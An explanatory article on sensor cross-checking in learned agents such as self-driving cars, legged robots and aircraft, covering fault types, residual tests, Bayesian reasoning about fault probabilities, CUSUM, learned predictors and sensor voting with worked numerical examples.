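# How learned agents handle conflicting sensors and detect faults their sensors share

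## Sensors, redundancy and learned agents: the background

Sensor cross-checking means comparing two or more sources of the same fact to notice when one of them is wrong. Aircraft and industrial plants have long depended on it. The same need now arises in learned agents, which are systems that learn their mapping from inputs to actions from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote by hand. Examples include cars that steer and robots that walk using neural networks. A learned agent normally acts on one input for a given fact, the primary source, and may have a second input, the checking source, to test the first. For example, a car might estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image and also carry a radar that measures the same distance.

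### From readings to actions

A learned agent's policy is a function that takes the latest observation and returns an action: aₜ = π(oₜ), where oₜ is everything the sensors delivered at time t, aₜ is the action, and π is the policy that training produced. The agent evaluates this function many times a second, and each action changes what the sensors measure next.

Legged robots are a clear example of this control loop. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) divides their sensors into proprioceptive ones, which measure the robot's own body (joint angles, rotation, acceleration), and exteroceptive ones, such as cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), which measure the surroundings. The policy typically outputs target joint positions about 50 to 200 times a second, and a motor controller running at a higher rate converts them into torques.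 The networks are small by current standards, with fewer than ten million parameters. Developers commonly train them entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score.

The four-legged robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) has a policy that takes 203 numbers at each step and returns 29. Of the inputs, 117 come from body sensing, 32 come from a separate network that condenses terrain measurements, and 54 describe the gait. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes a two-legged robot on wheels that moves "blind", without any view of the terrain. Its policy uses the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the leg joint angles, the joint speeds and the two most recent actions. In both robots, a faulty sensor changes a few of the input numbers, and the policy still returns an action. Policies of this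 kind have no built-in way to reject an input, so someone has to add one.

Driving software comes in two broad designs, and the difference matters for cross-checking. The traditional design is a pipeline of separate modules. Perception finds the objects, prediction forecasts their movement, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Where there are several sensors, a fusion module combines them. The simplest example in Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, has one obstacle detector for the lidar, one for the camera, and a third module that merges their two lists. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that the pipeline gives each module clear objectives and that people can interpret its failures fairly easily, but that the interfaces between modules discard information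 from the original sensor data. Mistakes also pass from one module to the next, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls error propagation.

The rival design trains the system end to end. Guan and colleagues define this as optimising the whole mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs for the final action or planned path. The narrowest version maps camera pixels directly to a steering command. Most recent systems keep internal stages for detecting objects or mapping the road, but train those stages together to improve the final plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this approach is displacing the pipeline as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. That is an advocate's judgement, but the research literature on such systems is clearly growing.

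In a pipeline, an engineer can compare the camera's and radar's distance estimates, both in metres, with a few lines of code. A fully end-to-end network may not contain these separate estimates. It takes in pixels and radar echoes and outputs a path, and the weight given to each input is set during training. To compare the sources, designers must either make the network output the quantity they want to compare or run a separate monitor beside it. Antonante and colleagues use a separate monitor for perception modules, treating each module as a black box and testing whether its outputs are plausible and consistent with those of the others. They do this because one can rarely measure whether a module is failing but can always inspect its outputs.

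### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault causes the component to stop behaving as intended. Suppose a knock bends the bracket that holds a car's radar. The bent bracket is the fault. The radar then places a parked van at the wrong angle, which is an error. If the car brakes hard for the van when the van is not in its lane, that is a failure.

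A fault need not cause an error, and an error need not cause a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If a distance sensor freezes at 50 m, the fault is dormant for as long as the obstacle really is 50 m away. Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A wrong angle at a radar's output is a failure to the radar's maker, but an internal error to the maker of the car that uses it.

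Definitions of "fault" vary in breadth. The strict ISO 26262 sense excludes fog in front of a lidar, because the lidar itself is not defective (a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits). Possenti and colleagues do count fog as a fault. Antonante and colleagues go further and include a neural network that runs correctly but gives a wrong result on an unfamiliar image. The broad definition suits this subject better, because a wrong distance causes an agent the same trouble whether it comes from a cracked lens, fog or the software that calculated the distance from the image.

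### The measurement model and the common fault types

One line of algebra holds the parts of a reading together:

y = Hx + e + f

Here x is the true state of the world, which the agent does not know, and y is the list of readings, which it does. H is a matrix that translates the state into what each sensor would report if it were perfect. The term e is noise, the small random scatter that every healthy sensor has, and f is the fault, which is zero as long as the sensor works properly. If two sensors both measure one distance x in metres, H is just a column of two ones, and the model becomes two equations:

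y₁ = x + e₁ + f₁

y₂ = x + e₂ + f₂

If the second sensor reported in feet, its entry in H would be about 3.28. The noise is usually assumed to average zero and follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The standard deviation describes the width of this curve. About 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the truth, and about 95% fall within two.

Faults differ in how f varies over time. The examples below draw on Possenti and colleagues' catalogue, which covers cameras, lidar and radar.

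| Fault type | Behaviour of the reading | The fault term f | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Off by a constant amount | A constant | A radar sits crooked on its mount, so every angle is off by the same amount |
| Frozen value | Stays the same whatever happens | Whatever keeps y constant as x changes | A dead camera pixel stays dark or bright |
| Drift | Off by an amount that grows slowly | Starts near zero and grows | Heat gradually shifts a lidar's calibration |
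| Dropout | No reading arrives | Undefined, because there is no y | A software driver crashes and the data stop |
| Spike | Jumps briefly, then recovers | Large for a moment, otherwise zero | A radio echo off a roadside structure appears as a ghost object |
| Delay | Correct, but for an earlier moment | The old value of x minus the present one | A radar's processor falls behind and sends an outdated list of objects |

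Some of these faults are easier to detect than others. Dropout is obvious because the data are missing. Bias is one of the most common faults and is difficult to detect, according to *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024), and drift is hard to notice in its early stages. The review also lists gain faults, in which the sensor multiplies every change by the wrong factor, and excessive noise, in which e grows beyond what the designers allowed for.

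The size of the error from a frozen or delayed reading depends on what the agent is doing. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m per second and its distance reading freezes at 50 m, the reading is 10 m too long after one second and 20 m too long after two. If the reading is instead half a second late, it is 5 m too long for as long as the car keeps its speed. Both faults are dangerous because they make the obstacle appear farther away than it is, and neither shows up in a test with the car parked.

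Possenti and colleagues instead sort their catalogue by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Knowing the origin helps a repair shop fix the fault, but the agent has only the symptom to go on, and different origins can produce the same symptom. For example, a bent bracket and a wrong calibration file can both cause a constant offset.

### Three kinds of redundancy

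An agent has redundancy when it has more than one way to know a fact. The most direct form is duplicate sensors, two or more of the same model measuring the same thing. Their readings are easy to compare because they share units and expected noise. Domajnko notes that extra sensors make a repair less urgent but raise the cost of the system. A more serious drawback is that identical devices have identical weaknesses, so two cameras facing the same low sun will both produce washed-out images.

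Dissimilar sensors measure the same fact by different physical means. A camera needs light and can only estimate depth from geometry, while a radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed, and works in the dark and in most bad weather. A radio echo that creates a ghost object in the radar data doesn't affect the camera image, and sun glare that blinds the camera leaves the radar largely unaffected. However, dissimilar sensors are harder to compare. They sit at different points on the car and measure at different moments, so the software has to convert their measurements to a common position and time before it can subtract one from the other. If vibration has shifted one sensor relative to the other, or if the timestamps have slipped, the two can disagree even though each is measuring correctly from its own position. Some causes can also affect dissimilar sensors together. Rain is on Possenti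 and colleagues' list for cameras, lidar and radar, and is an example of a shared upstream fault, a single cause that corrupts several sources before anything compares them.

Analytical redundancy checks a sensor without a second sensor for the same quantity. The agent calculates the expected reading from other sensors and a model, then compares it with the actual one. If the obstacle was 50 m away a second ago and the wheel sensors show a steady 10 m per second, the distance should now be 40 m, so a camera reading of 50 m is suspect. Frey and colleagues note that in many modern legged robots, the torque at a joint is very nearly proportional to the current in its motor. The current could therefore be used to check a dedicated torque sensor.

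Domajnko splits such checks into direct ones, which compare readings at a single instant, and temporal ones, which track readings over a period and compare them with the commands sent to the motors. Only temporal checks can expose a faulty motor as well as a faulty sensor. A common temporal check uses a virtual sensor: an engineer writes a model of the system, an estimator such as a Kalman filter (an algorithm that updates a prediction with each new reading) computes the expected value, and the software raises an alarm when the real reading differs from it by more than a threshold. But errors in the model or its inputs can make the expected value wrong too. Worn tyres or a slipping wheel would distort the 40 m in the example above, just as a bad camera would distort the 50 m.

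All three kinds of redundancy lead to the same quantity, the residual. This is the difference between what a source reports and what the other sources, or a model, predict that it should report:

r = y − ŷ

where ŷ is the prediction. An error, in the ISO sense, is the distance between a reading and the truth, and the agent can never compute it, because it does not have the truth. It can compute a residual. With two sensors on one distance, the second reading serves as the prediction for the first, and the two equations of the measurement model give

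r = y₁ − y₂ = (e₁ − e₂) + (f₁ − f₂)

The true distance x cancels out, leaving only noise and any fault in the residual, so a nonzero residual does not by itself prove a fault. A fault of the same size in both readings would also cancel, which is why shared upstream faults are so hard to catch.

### The running example

Suppose a car with a learned policy approaches an obstacle. The policy acts on a distance estimate from the camera, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 m. A radar, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, checks that estimate. One reason to design around the camera, despite its lower precision, is that cameras provide the richest information about what an object is.

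| | Camera (primary) | Radar (checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 2 m | 1 m |
| Probability of a fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reading in case one | 50 m | 42 m |
| Reading in case two | 54 m | 42 m |

A healthy sensor reports the true distance plus normal noise. A faulty one may report any value from 0 to 100 m with equal probability, whatever the true distance. We assume for now that the two sensors fail independently, so a fault in one leaves the probability of a fault in the other at 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented and simplified. The uniform distribution fits a spike or a long-frozen value better than a small bias, which would keep the reading close to the truth.

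In both cases the agent has two numbers and a moving car, and it faces three questions.

1. Is something wrong? The gap between the readings might be ordinary noise. Deciding that it is not is detection.
2. Which source is wrong? This is isolation, for which Antonante and colleagues use the name fault identification. They separate it from detection partly because different faults call for different responses.
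3. What should the agent do? It could combine the readings into one estimate (fusion) or choose one and ignore the other. It could also defer, which means giving the decision to something else, such as a simpler controller, a person or a routine that brings the car to a safe stop.

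## What a disagreement between two sensors shows

Two sources disagree when their residual is too large for ordinary noise to be a plausible explanation. Even then, the cause may be harmless.

### Harmless reasons for a gap

If the noises of the two sensors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up in the residual:

σᵣ² = σ₁² + σ₂² = 2² + 1² = 5, so σᵣ = √5 ≈ 2.24 m

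A healthy camera and a healthy radar will therefore differ by more than 2.24 m in about 32% of comparisons.

A timing difference between the sensors widens the gap further. If the camera image is a tenth of a second older than the radar echo and the car is approaching the obstacle at 30 m per second, the camera distance is 3 m too long, which is more than one standard deviation of the residual. An engineer can correct for this lag if it is known; otherwise it is a delay fault.

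Sensors can also measure slightly different things under the same name. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) compared a depth camera with a lidar on a small test car approaching a stop sign. The camera's distance was the median depth over the sign's pixels, and the lidar's was the distance to the nearest cluster of laser returns, which may be a different surface. They rescaled the lidar range ℓ to match the camera's distance with a linear formula, αℓ + β, fitted on clean data. Even so, predicting the camera's distance directly from the lidar gave large, unstable errors, so they used the lidar only to decide when the camera needed correcting.

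A sensor may also report nothing because it could not have seen the object. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) deals with this in networks of roadside sensors by allowing a third answer, "unknown", beside "exists" and "does not exist". If an object is outside a sensor's field of view or hidden behind something, that sensor's evidence counts towards "unknown" and doesn't contradict the other sensors.

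Gaps of this kind are common in practice. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded drives, with no artificial faults. Of 187,544 real objects, 8.6% were detected only by the camera and 22.4% only by the lidar, so the two disagreed about 31% of them. The share detected only by the camera varied with the type of object and was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks. These figures would change with a different pair of detectors. Every miss counts as a fault under the broad definition, but a monitor that raised an alarm at each of these disagreements would do so for nearly a third of the objects. A useful monitor has to account for how often, and where, its sources normally disagree.

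### The threshold test

The simplest test divides the residual by its standard deviation and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a fixed number k:

alarm if |r| / σᵣ > k

The gap is 8 m (3.6 standard deviations) in case one and 12 m (5.4 standard deviations) in case two. A 3-sigma test (k = 3) raises an alarm in both cases because its threshold here is 6.7 m.

Healthy sensors exceed a threshold of three standard deviations in only 0.27% of checks. But a monitor that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if the checks are independent, the driver of a car with nothing wrong would get about 97 false alarms an hour. If the noise persists from one check to the next, the average number of checks over the threshold stays the same, but they cluster, so there are fewer separate alarms and each lasts longer.

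Hu and Seiler's *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems* gives the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent checks as 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, where P is the chance of a false alarm in a single check. With a 3-sigma test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24% after ten seconds of driving (100 checks).

Raising the threshold sharply reduces false alarms, but more real faults go undetected. The table applies four thresholds to the running example. The last two columns give the probability that a single check detects a sensor with a constant bias.

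| Threshold | Gap needed | False alarms per hour | Catches a 5 m bias | Catches a 10 m bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 4.5 m | 1,638 | 59% | 99% |
| 3 sigma | 6.7 m | 97 | 22% | 93% |
| 4 sigma | 8.9 m | 2.3 | 4% | 68% |
| 5 sigma | 11.2 m | 0.02 (one in 48 hours) | 0.3% | 30% |

Hu and Seiler calculated how the alarm threshold affects the reliability of an aircraft's sensors when it relies on a primary sensor and switches permanently to a backup at the first alarm. The alarm goes off when the residual, a signal used to detect faults, exceeds the threshold. Each sensor has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the threshold is very low, a false alarm soon forces the switch and leaves the aircraft with one sensor. If it is very high, the system misses a real failure and keeps using the bad sensor. Either way, the pair is no more reliable than one sensor. For a fault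 ten times the size of the noise, a well-chosen threshold in between brings the pair's failure probability close to one in a million per hour. For a fault no larger than the noise, some thresholds make the pair less reliable than a single sensor, because false alarms become more likely than detections. Hu and Seiler doubt that a real system would reach the one-in-a-million figure, since their calculation leaves out failures in any extra sensors used to compute the residual.

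The alarm can be graded. Tsai and colleagues set two thresholds for the gap. Below the lower one, their software uses the camera's distance unchanged. Above the upper one, it uses only a corrected distance, and in between it mixes the two in proportion to the gap.

### How probable is a fault, given the gap?

Two healthy sensors differ by 3.6 standard deviations or more in about 1 in 2,900 checks. An agent that sees such a gap needs to know how likely it is that both sensors are healthy, which is a different probability and usually not 1 in 2,900. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, and the result depends on the base rate of faults, meaning how common they were before the check.

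The calculation starts with the probabilities before any reading arrives. Each sensor has a fault with probability 0.001, independently of the other.

- Neither is faulty: 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001
- Only the camera is faulty: 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999
- Only the radar is faulty: 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999
- Both are faulty: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The next step is to ask how well each possibility predicts the gap. If both sensors are healthy, the gap follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of √5 m. The height of that curve at a gap r is the probability per metre of seeing a gap of that size:

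p(r) = (1 / √(2π × 5)) × e^(−r²/10)

For r = 8 this is 0.178 × e^(−6.4) ≈ 0.000296. For r = 12 it is 0.178 × e^(−14.4) ≈ 0.0000000994. If a sensor is faulty, its reading can fall anywhere in a range of 100 m, so the probability is 1/100 = 0.01 per metre whatever the gap. (This assumes that the obstacle was equally likely to be at any distance in that range, and it ignores small effects near the two ends.)

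Multiplying each starting probability by its prediction gives a weight, and dividing each weight by the total gives the updated probability. The weights below are in millionths.

| | Weight, case one (8 m) | Probability | Weight, case two (12 m) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither faulty | 295.8 | 93.7% | 0.099 | 0.5% |
| Only the camera faulty | 9.99 | 3.2% | 9.99 | 49.7% |
| Only the radar faulty | 9.99 | 3.2% | 9.99 | 49.7% |
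| Both faulty | 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Total | 315.8 | | 20.09 | |

In case one, the 8 m gap sets off a 3-sigma alarm, but there is still about a 94% probability that nothing is wrong. In case two, where the gap is 12 m, that probability is about 0.5%. The difference is so large because the normal curve falls very fast. A 12 m gap is about 3,000 times less likely than an 8 m gap if both sensors are healthy, while both gaps are equally likely if there is a fault. Noise and a fault are equally likely explanations for a gap of about 9.5 m, so an alarm for a gap between 6.7 m and 9.5 m is more likely to be noise than a fault.

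The camera and radar rows are identical, so the gap does not show which sensor is at fault. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about camera-radar disagreement in general.

The base rate matters so much in case one because the evidence is only moderately strong. An 8 m gap is about 34 times as likely with a fault as without one, but before the readings, two healthy sensors were about 500 times as likely as a fault. If faults were ten times as common, at 1 in 100 per sensor, the probability that neither sensor is faulty would drop from 94% to 59% for the same readings. At 1 in 100,000, it would be 99.9%.

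The same thing happens with more realistic sensors. In *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues analysed two identical altitude sensors on an aircraft, with a threshold test that detects 99.95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2.71% of checks on healthy sensors. They assumed a mean time to failure of about 1,000 hours, so the probability that either sensor has failed by the end of the first hour is about 0.2%. By these figures, only about 7% of the alarms at that point are real, even though the test detects almost every fault.

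Base rates are hard to measure because faults are rare. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, gathered logs from 1,396 real drone flights and note that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly. A rate estimated from a few hundred flights could therefore rest on one or two events. The 0.5% in case two is also uncertain, because it assumes that the noise follows the normal curve more than five standard deviations out, where hardly anyone has enough data to check. If healthy sensors produce extreme readings more often than the curve predicts, the true probability that nothing is wrong is higher.

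### Adding up evidence over time

Noise changes from one reading to the next, whereas many faults persist, so taking more readings can help an agent tell them apart. Suppose that in case one the sensors also differ by 8 m in the next pair of readings, a tenth of a second later. If the noise is independent each time and a fault adds a constant offset, the probability that both sensors are healthy falls from 94% to about 3%.

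A chi-square test applies this idea over a fixed window. It squares each scaled residual and adds up the last n of them:

S = (r₁/σᵣ)² + (r₂/σᵣ)² + … + (rₙ/σᵣ)²

With healthy sensors and independent noise, S follows a chi-square distribution with an average of n. For a window of ten checks, or one second, S averages 10 and exceeds 26.9 in 0.27% of windows, the same false-alarm probability as a single 3-sigma check. A steady 5 m bias raises the average to 60. A single 3-sigma check detects that bias only 22% of the time, while a window full of faulty checks detects it more than 99% of the time. However, it takes about four faulty checks for the average of S to pass the threshold and ten to fill the window, and the car travels 10 m in that second.

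If the noise is not independent, the stated threshold is wrong, so it is safer to set the threshold from measured healthy residuals than from the textbook distribution. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), a study of false data in electricity grids, reports a false-alarm rate of 22% for a conventional chi-square check under correlated noise. The study's own test kept its rate near the target when its thresholds were set on normal data with the same kind of noise.

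Squaring also discards the sign of each residual. That is wasteful, because a biased sensor is off in the same direction every time, while noise goes both ways. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the sign:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + rₜ/σᵣ − k), alarm if gₜ > h

Here k is a small allowance that the test subtracts at every step, and h is the alarm level. This k is different from the k in the threshold test. A second sum uses the residuals with their signs reversed to catch biases in the other direction. With k = 0.5, healthy residuals lower the sum by 0.5 per check on average, so it keeps returning to zero. A bias of one standard deviation instead raises it by 0.5 per check, so it reaches h = 5 after about ten checks. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, each point in a cumulative sum uses all the measurements so far, while a fixed 3-sigma test uses only the latest.

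The statistics software maker JMP has published the average number of checks that each test needs with these settings. Converted to ten checks a second and the noise of the running example, its figures become:

| Steady bias in the gap | 3-sigma test | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (time between false alarms) | 37 s | 47 s |
| 1.1 m | 15.5 s | 3.8 s |
| 2.2 m | 4.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 4.5 m | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
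| 6.7 m | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

With a 2.2 m bias, the car travels 44 m before the 3-sigma test detects the fault and about 10 m before the cumulative sum does. The 3-sigma test is slightly faster for large faults, so it makes sense to run both. A false alarm every 47 seconds is still far too many, but raising h is worth the added delay. By a standard approximation, doubling h to 10 reduces false alarms to about one every two hours and lengthens the detection delay for a 2.2 m bias from one second to two.

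### Learned predictors as the source of the expected value

Many signals have neither a second sensor nor a simple physical law to supply the expected value. For example, no practical formula predicts the next image from a gripper's camera while the robot handles a loose cable. Engineers can instead learn the expected value from data. They record the system while it is healthy, train a model to predict one reading from the others or from the recent past, and set the threshold from the size of the model's errors on healthy data it did not train on. In operation, the monitor applies the same tests to the residual as before.

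Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, tested this on a 12-litre truck engine, using 217 measurements at steady combinations of speed and torque. For each of five sensors, including those for air pressure, air flow and nitrogen oxides, they fitted a model that predicts the reading from engine speed, torque and the other four sensors. They corrupted the readings with five kinds of artificial fault: an offset, a wrong scale, added noise, intermittent zeros and a cap on high values. The monitor checked 20 measurements at a time and raised an alarm when enough of them had unusually large prediction errors. To make the test harder, they evaluated the monitor only at engine speeds missing from the training data.

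The monitor raised an alarm for 80.0% of the 31,500 groups with an artificial fault and for 171 of the 2,520 healthy groups (6.8%). An alarm is about 12 times as likely with a fault as without one. If 1 group in 100 were faulty, only about 11% of alarms would come from faulty groups. It is hard to say how these results would carry over to a moving vehicle, because the faults were artificial and the engine was always in a steady state. Dahiya and Gupta warn that a physical change in the engine or an error in the model can set off an alarm, so an alarm does not confirm that a sensor has failed.

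This last problem affects all learned predictors. A model trained on ordinary data predicts ordinary behaviour, so its residual grows both when a sensor is wrong and when something unusual happens. Suppose another car cuts in ahead and the camera's distance reading suddenly drops from 50 m to 20 m. The reading is correct, but a predictor that forecasts a smooth decrease is off by nearly 30 m. The radar reading would also drop to 20 m, so the residual between the two sensors would stay small. This is a good reason to keep a second sensor even when a predictor is available, although a fault common to both sensors would also produce a large prediction residual and a small residual between the sensors.

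Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, saw a mild version of this on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs to predict the next camera images and joint readings from recent ones and the robot's actions. Their monitor raised an alarm when the model's uncertainty about its prediction was unusually high. It flagged 95.1% of failed runs, mostly dropped cables, and correctly passed 87.9% of normal ones, but these percentages are rough because the evaluation had only nine failed and seven normal runs. The model's uncertainty also rose during normal attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts made up only a small part of the training data.

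Some monitors don't try to separate the two. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) define an anomaly as any behaviour of a tracked road user that is absent or rare in the training data. This suits their purpose of collecting unusual cases for engineers to study later. Such an anomaly would be a poor reason for a car to disregard its camera, since it often needs the camera most in unusual situations.

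A monitor can avoid some false alarms by recognising unfamiliar operating conditions and withholding alarms there. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) reports that this improved diagnosis in all its case studies, because it suppressed more false alarms than real ones. The paper adds that this balance depends on the data. A serious fault can look as unfamiliar as a new operating condition, and the monitor would then withhold the alarm.

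## Deciding which sensor is wrong

A good test can show that one of two sources has a fault. To act on that, the agent has to isolate the fault, which means working out which source to stop using. With only two sources this is often impossible, however much they disagree.

### Why two sources are not enough

In case two of the running example, the camera reads 54 m, the radar reads 42 m, and each has a 49.7% probability of being the only faulty one. The agent would receive these same readings whether the obstacle is 42 m away and the camera is 12 m out, or it is 54 m away and the radar is 12 m out. If the fault is a constant bias, more readings don't help. After a hundred checks, the agent can be almost certain that something is wrong and still have no idea which sensor to drop. The radar's greater precision doesn't help either, because its 1 m standard deviation describes how much a healthy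 radar's readings scatter, not how often radars break. Navigators had the same problem with two chronometers, so their rule was to carry either one or three.

When two sensors have different fault rates, the one that fails more often is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the camera develops faults ten times as often as the radar, at 1 in 100 against 1 in 1,000. Given the same readings, there is then about a 91% chance that the camera is at fault and a 9% chance that the radar is. An agent that always drops the camera would be right in ten out of eleven such cases. In the other, it would discard the good reading and drive using the bad one. The 91% depends entirely on the ratio of the two fault rates, which is hard to measure. If the camera fails only three times as often as the radar, the chance that it is at fault falls to 75%.

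Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after one of each plane's two angle-of-attack sensors failed. These sensors are small vanes on the sides of the nose that measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. *An Innovative Angle of Attack Virtual Sensor for Physical-Analytical Redundant Measurement System* (2021) reports that on the second flight, the left vane reached 74.5° soon after lift-off while the right one never exceeded 15.3°, and the gap of about 59° lasted until the recording ended. An automatic function called MCAS acted on the left reading and pushed the nose down several times. A threshold test would have detected the gap at once, but it would not have shown which vane was wrong. A simple plausibility limit would probably have identified the left vane, because 74.5° is so extreme for an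 airliner. The first flight is a harder case because the gap was only about 20°.

Aircraft with three sensors face the same problem once they lose one. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes the usual practice, in which the flight software averages the two remaining sources. If they differ by more than a threshold, the software discards both and holds the last value it accepted, because it cannot tell which source is still valid. On a moving car, a held distance reading would soon be as misleading as one from a frozen sensor.

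### Voting among three or more sensors

Suppose the car in case two also has a lidar that reads 43 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m and the same 1 in 1,000 fault rate. Repeating the calculation with all three readings raises the probability that the camera is faulty from about 50% to 99%.

The software can benefit from the third sensor without calculating probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle, it can take the majority answer. Distance readings almost never match exactly, so for them it can take the median, the middle reading of the three. Here the median is 43 m and the average is 46.3 m. If the camera read 100 m instead of 54 m, the average would rise to 61.7 m, but the median would stay at 43 m. When one of the three sensors is faulty, the median stays within the range of the two healthy readings, so it limits the error even before the software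 has identified a fault.

A weighted vote uses all the readings but gives some more influence. In the aircraft scheme that Berdjag and colleagues describe, the middle reading gets a weight of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each, which gives 45.5 m in this example. The software drops any source that stays too far from the result for a set time. It then averages the other two, so the output jumps from 45.5 m to 42.5 m, which can disturb the controller. Berdjag and colleagues propose a softer vote that gradually reduces a source's weight as it moves away from its nearest neighbour. The weight reaches zero before the software drops the source, so the output stays smooth. In their simulations of an airliner with one oscillating angle-of-attack sensor, the soft vote detected the fault within 0.07 to 0.63 seconds.

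### How many sensors it takes

An agent needs at least 2k + 1 duplicate sensors to outvote k faulty ones. With only 2k, the k faulty sensors could all report the same wrong value, leaving the agent with k readings on each side. Only k + 1 sensors are needed to detect k faults, because a single healthy sensor can disagree with the faulty ones. Three sensors can therefore locate one fault and detect two, and five can locate two and detect four.

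The rule covers the worst case, in which faulty sensors may report anything, including the same wrong value. In practice, agents often need fewer sensors. If four sensors read 42, 43, 54 and 71 m, an agent can pick out the two healthy ones because only their readings are close, even though half the sensors have failed.

The voting rule depends on most of the sensors being healthy. If three sensors fail independently at 1 in 1,000 each, two or more are faulty at once only about 3 times in a million. But if one cause misleads two of them in the same way, the vote rejects the sensor that is right.

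Counting is harder when the sensors measure different things. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) studied a system that follows known linear equations. Up to s of its sensors may report anything, and the rest have no noise. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its full state. They proved that one can always recover the true state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

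To prove this, suppose two different states both fit the readings, and each requires at most s sensors to be wrong. Then at most 2s sensors are wrong under one state or the other, and the rest fit both. But if the rest determine the state, the two states must be the same. With duplicate sensors, at least one must remain after 2s are removed, so the minimum is again 2s + 1. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) uses the term "sparse observability index" for the largest number of sensors that a system can lose, in any combination, and remain observable. The system can tolerate half that many arbitrary faults, rounded down.

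The theorem shows why a third sensor is sometimes not enough. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle with a camera and a radar for distance and a wheel sensor for speed. Without the camera and the radar, the speed cannot give the distance, so these three sensors do not protect against one arbitrary fault. If the camera has a constant 12 m bias, both distances shrink at the speed the wheel sensor measures, so the tie remains. If the camera has frozen instead, its distance stays the same while the wheels turn, which breaks the tie. Replacing the wheel sensor with a third distance sensor would cover both faults, because any one of the three could supply the distance and, over time, the speed.

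### A calculated value as the third source

Analytical redundancy can also supply the third value. In *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment*, a 1988 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mulcare, Downing and Smith proposed calculating a sensor's value from other measurements and using the result to determine which of two disagreeing sensors is more correct.

*An Innovative Angle of Attack Virtual Sensor for Physical-Analytical Redundant Measurement System* applies this to airliners with two vanes. Its virtual sensor relies on the physics of lift. Until a wing approaches the stall, its lift rises in almost a straight line with the angle of attack, α. If the lift also equals the aircraft's weight W multiplied by the load factor n (1 in level flight, more in a tight turn), then

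nW = QS(a + bα), so α = (nW/(QS) − a) / b

Here S is the wing area and Q is the dynamic pressure, which depends on the airspeed and air density. The constants a and b come from a short calibration flight. At a given weight, a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up, so the angle can be calculated from speed and load factor without a vane. A Kalman filter combines this relation with GPS velocity, airspeed, accelerations and rotation rates, and estimates the wind at the same time.

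The software compares the three values in pairs. If both differences involving one sensor exceed their thresholds for a set number of samples in a row, it marks that sensor as invalid. It then averages the remaining values, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose the virtual sensor had read 14° while the vanes read 74.5° and 15.3°. The left vane would have differed from the other two values by about 60°, and those two would have differed from each other by 1.3°. In simulations of light aircraft, the virtual sensor's typical error ranged from about 0.9° in level flight to just under 3° in the worst stall manoeuvre, which is accurate enough to choose between vanes 20° apart.

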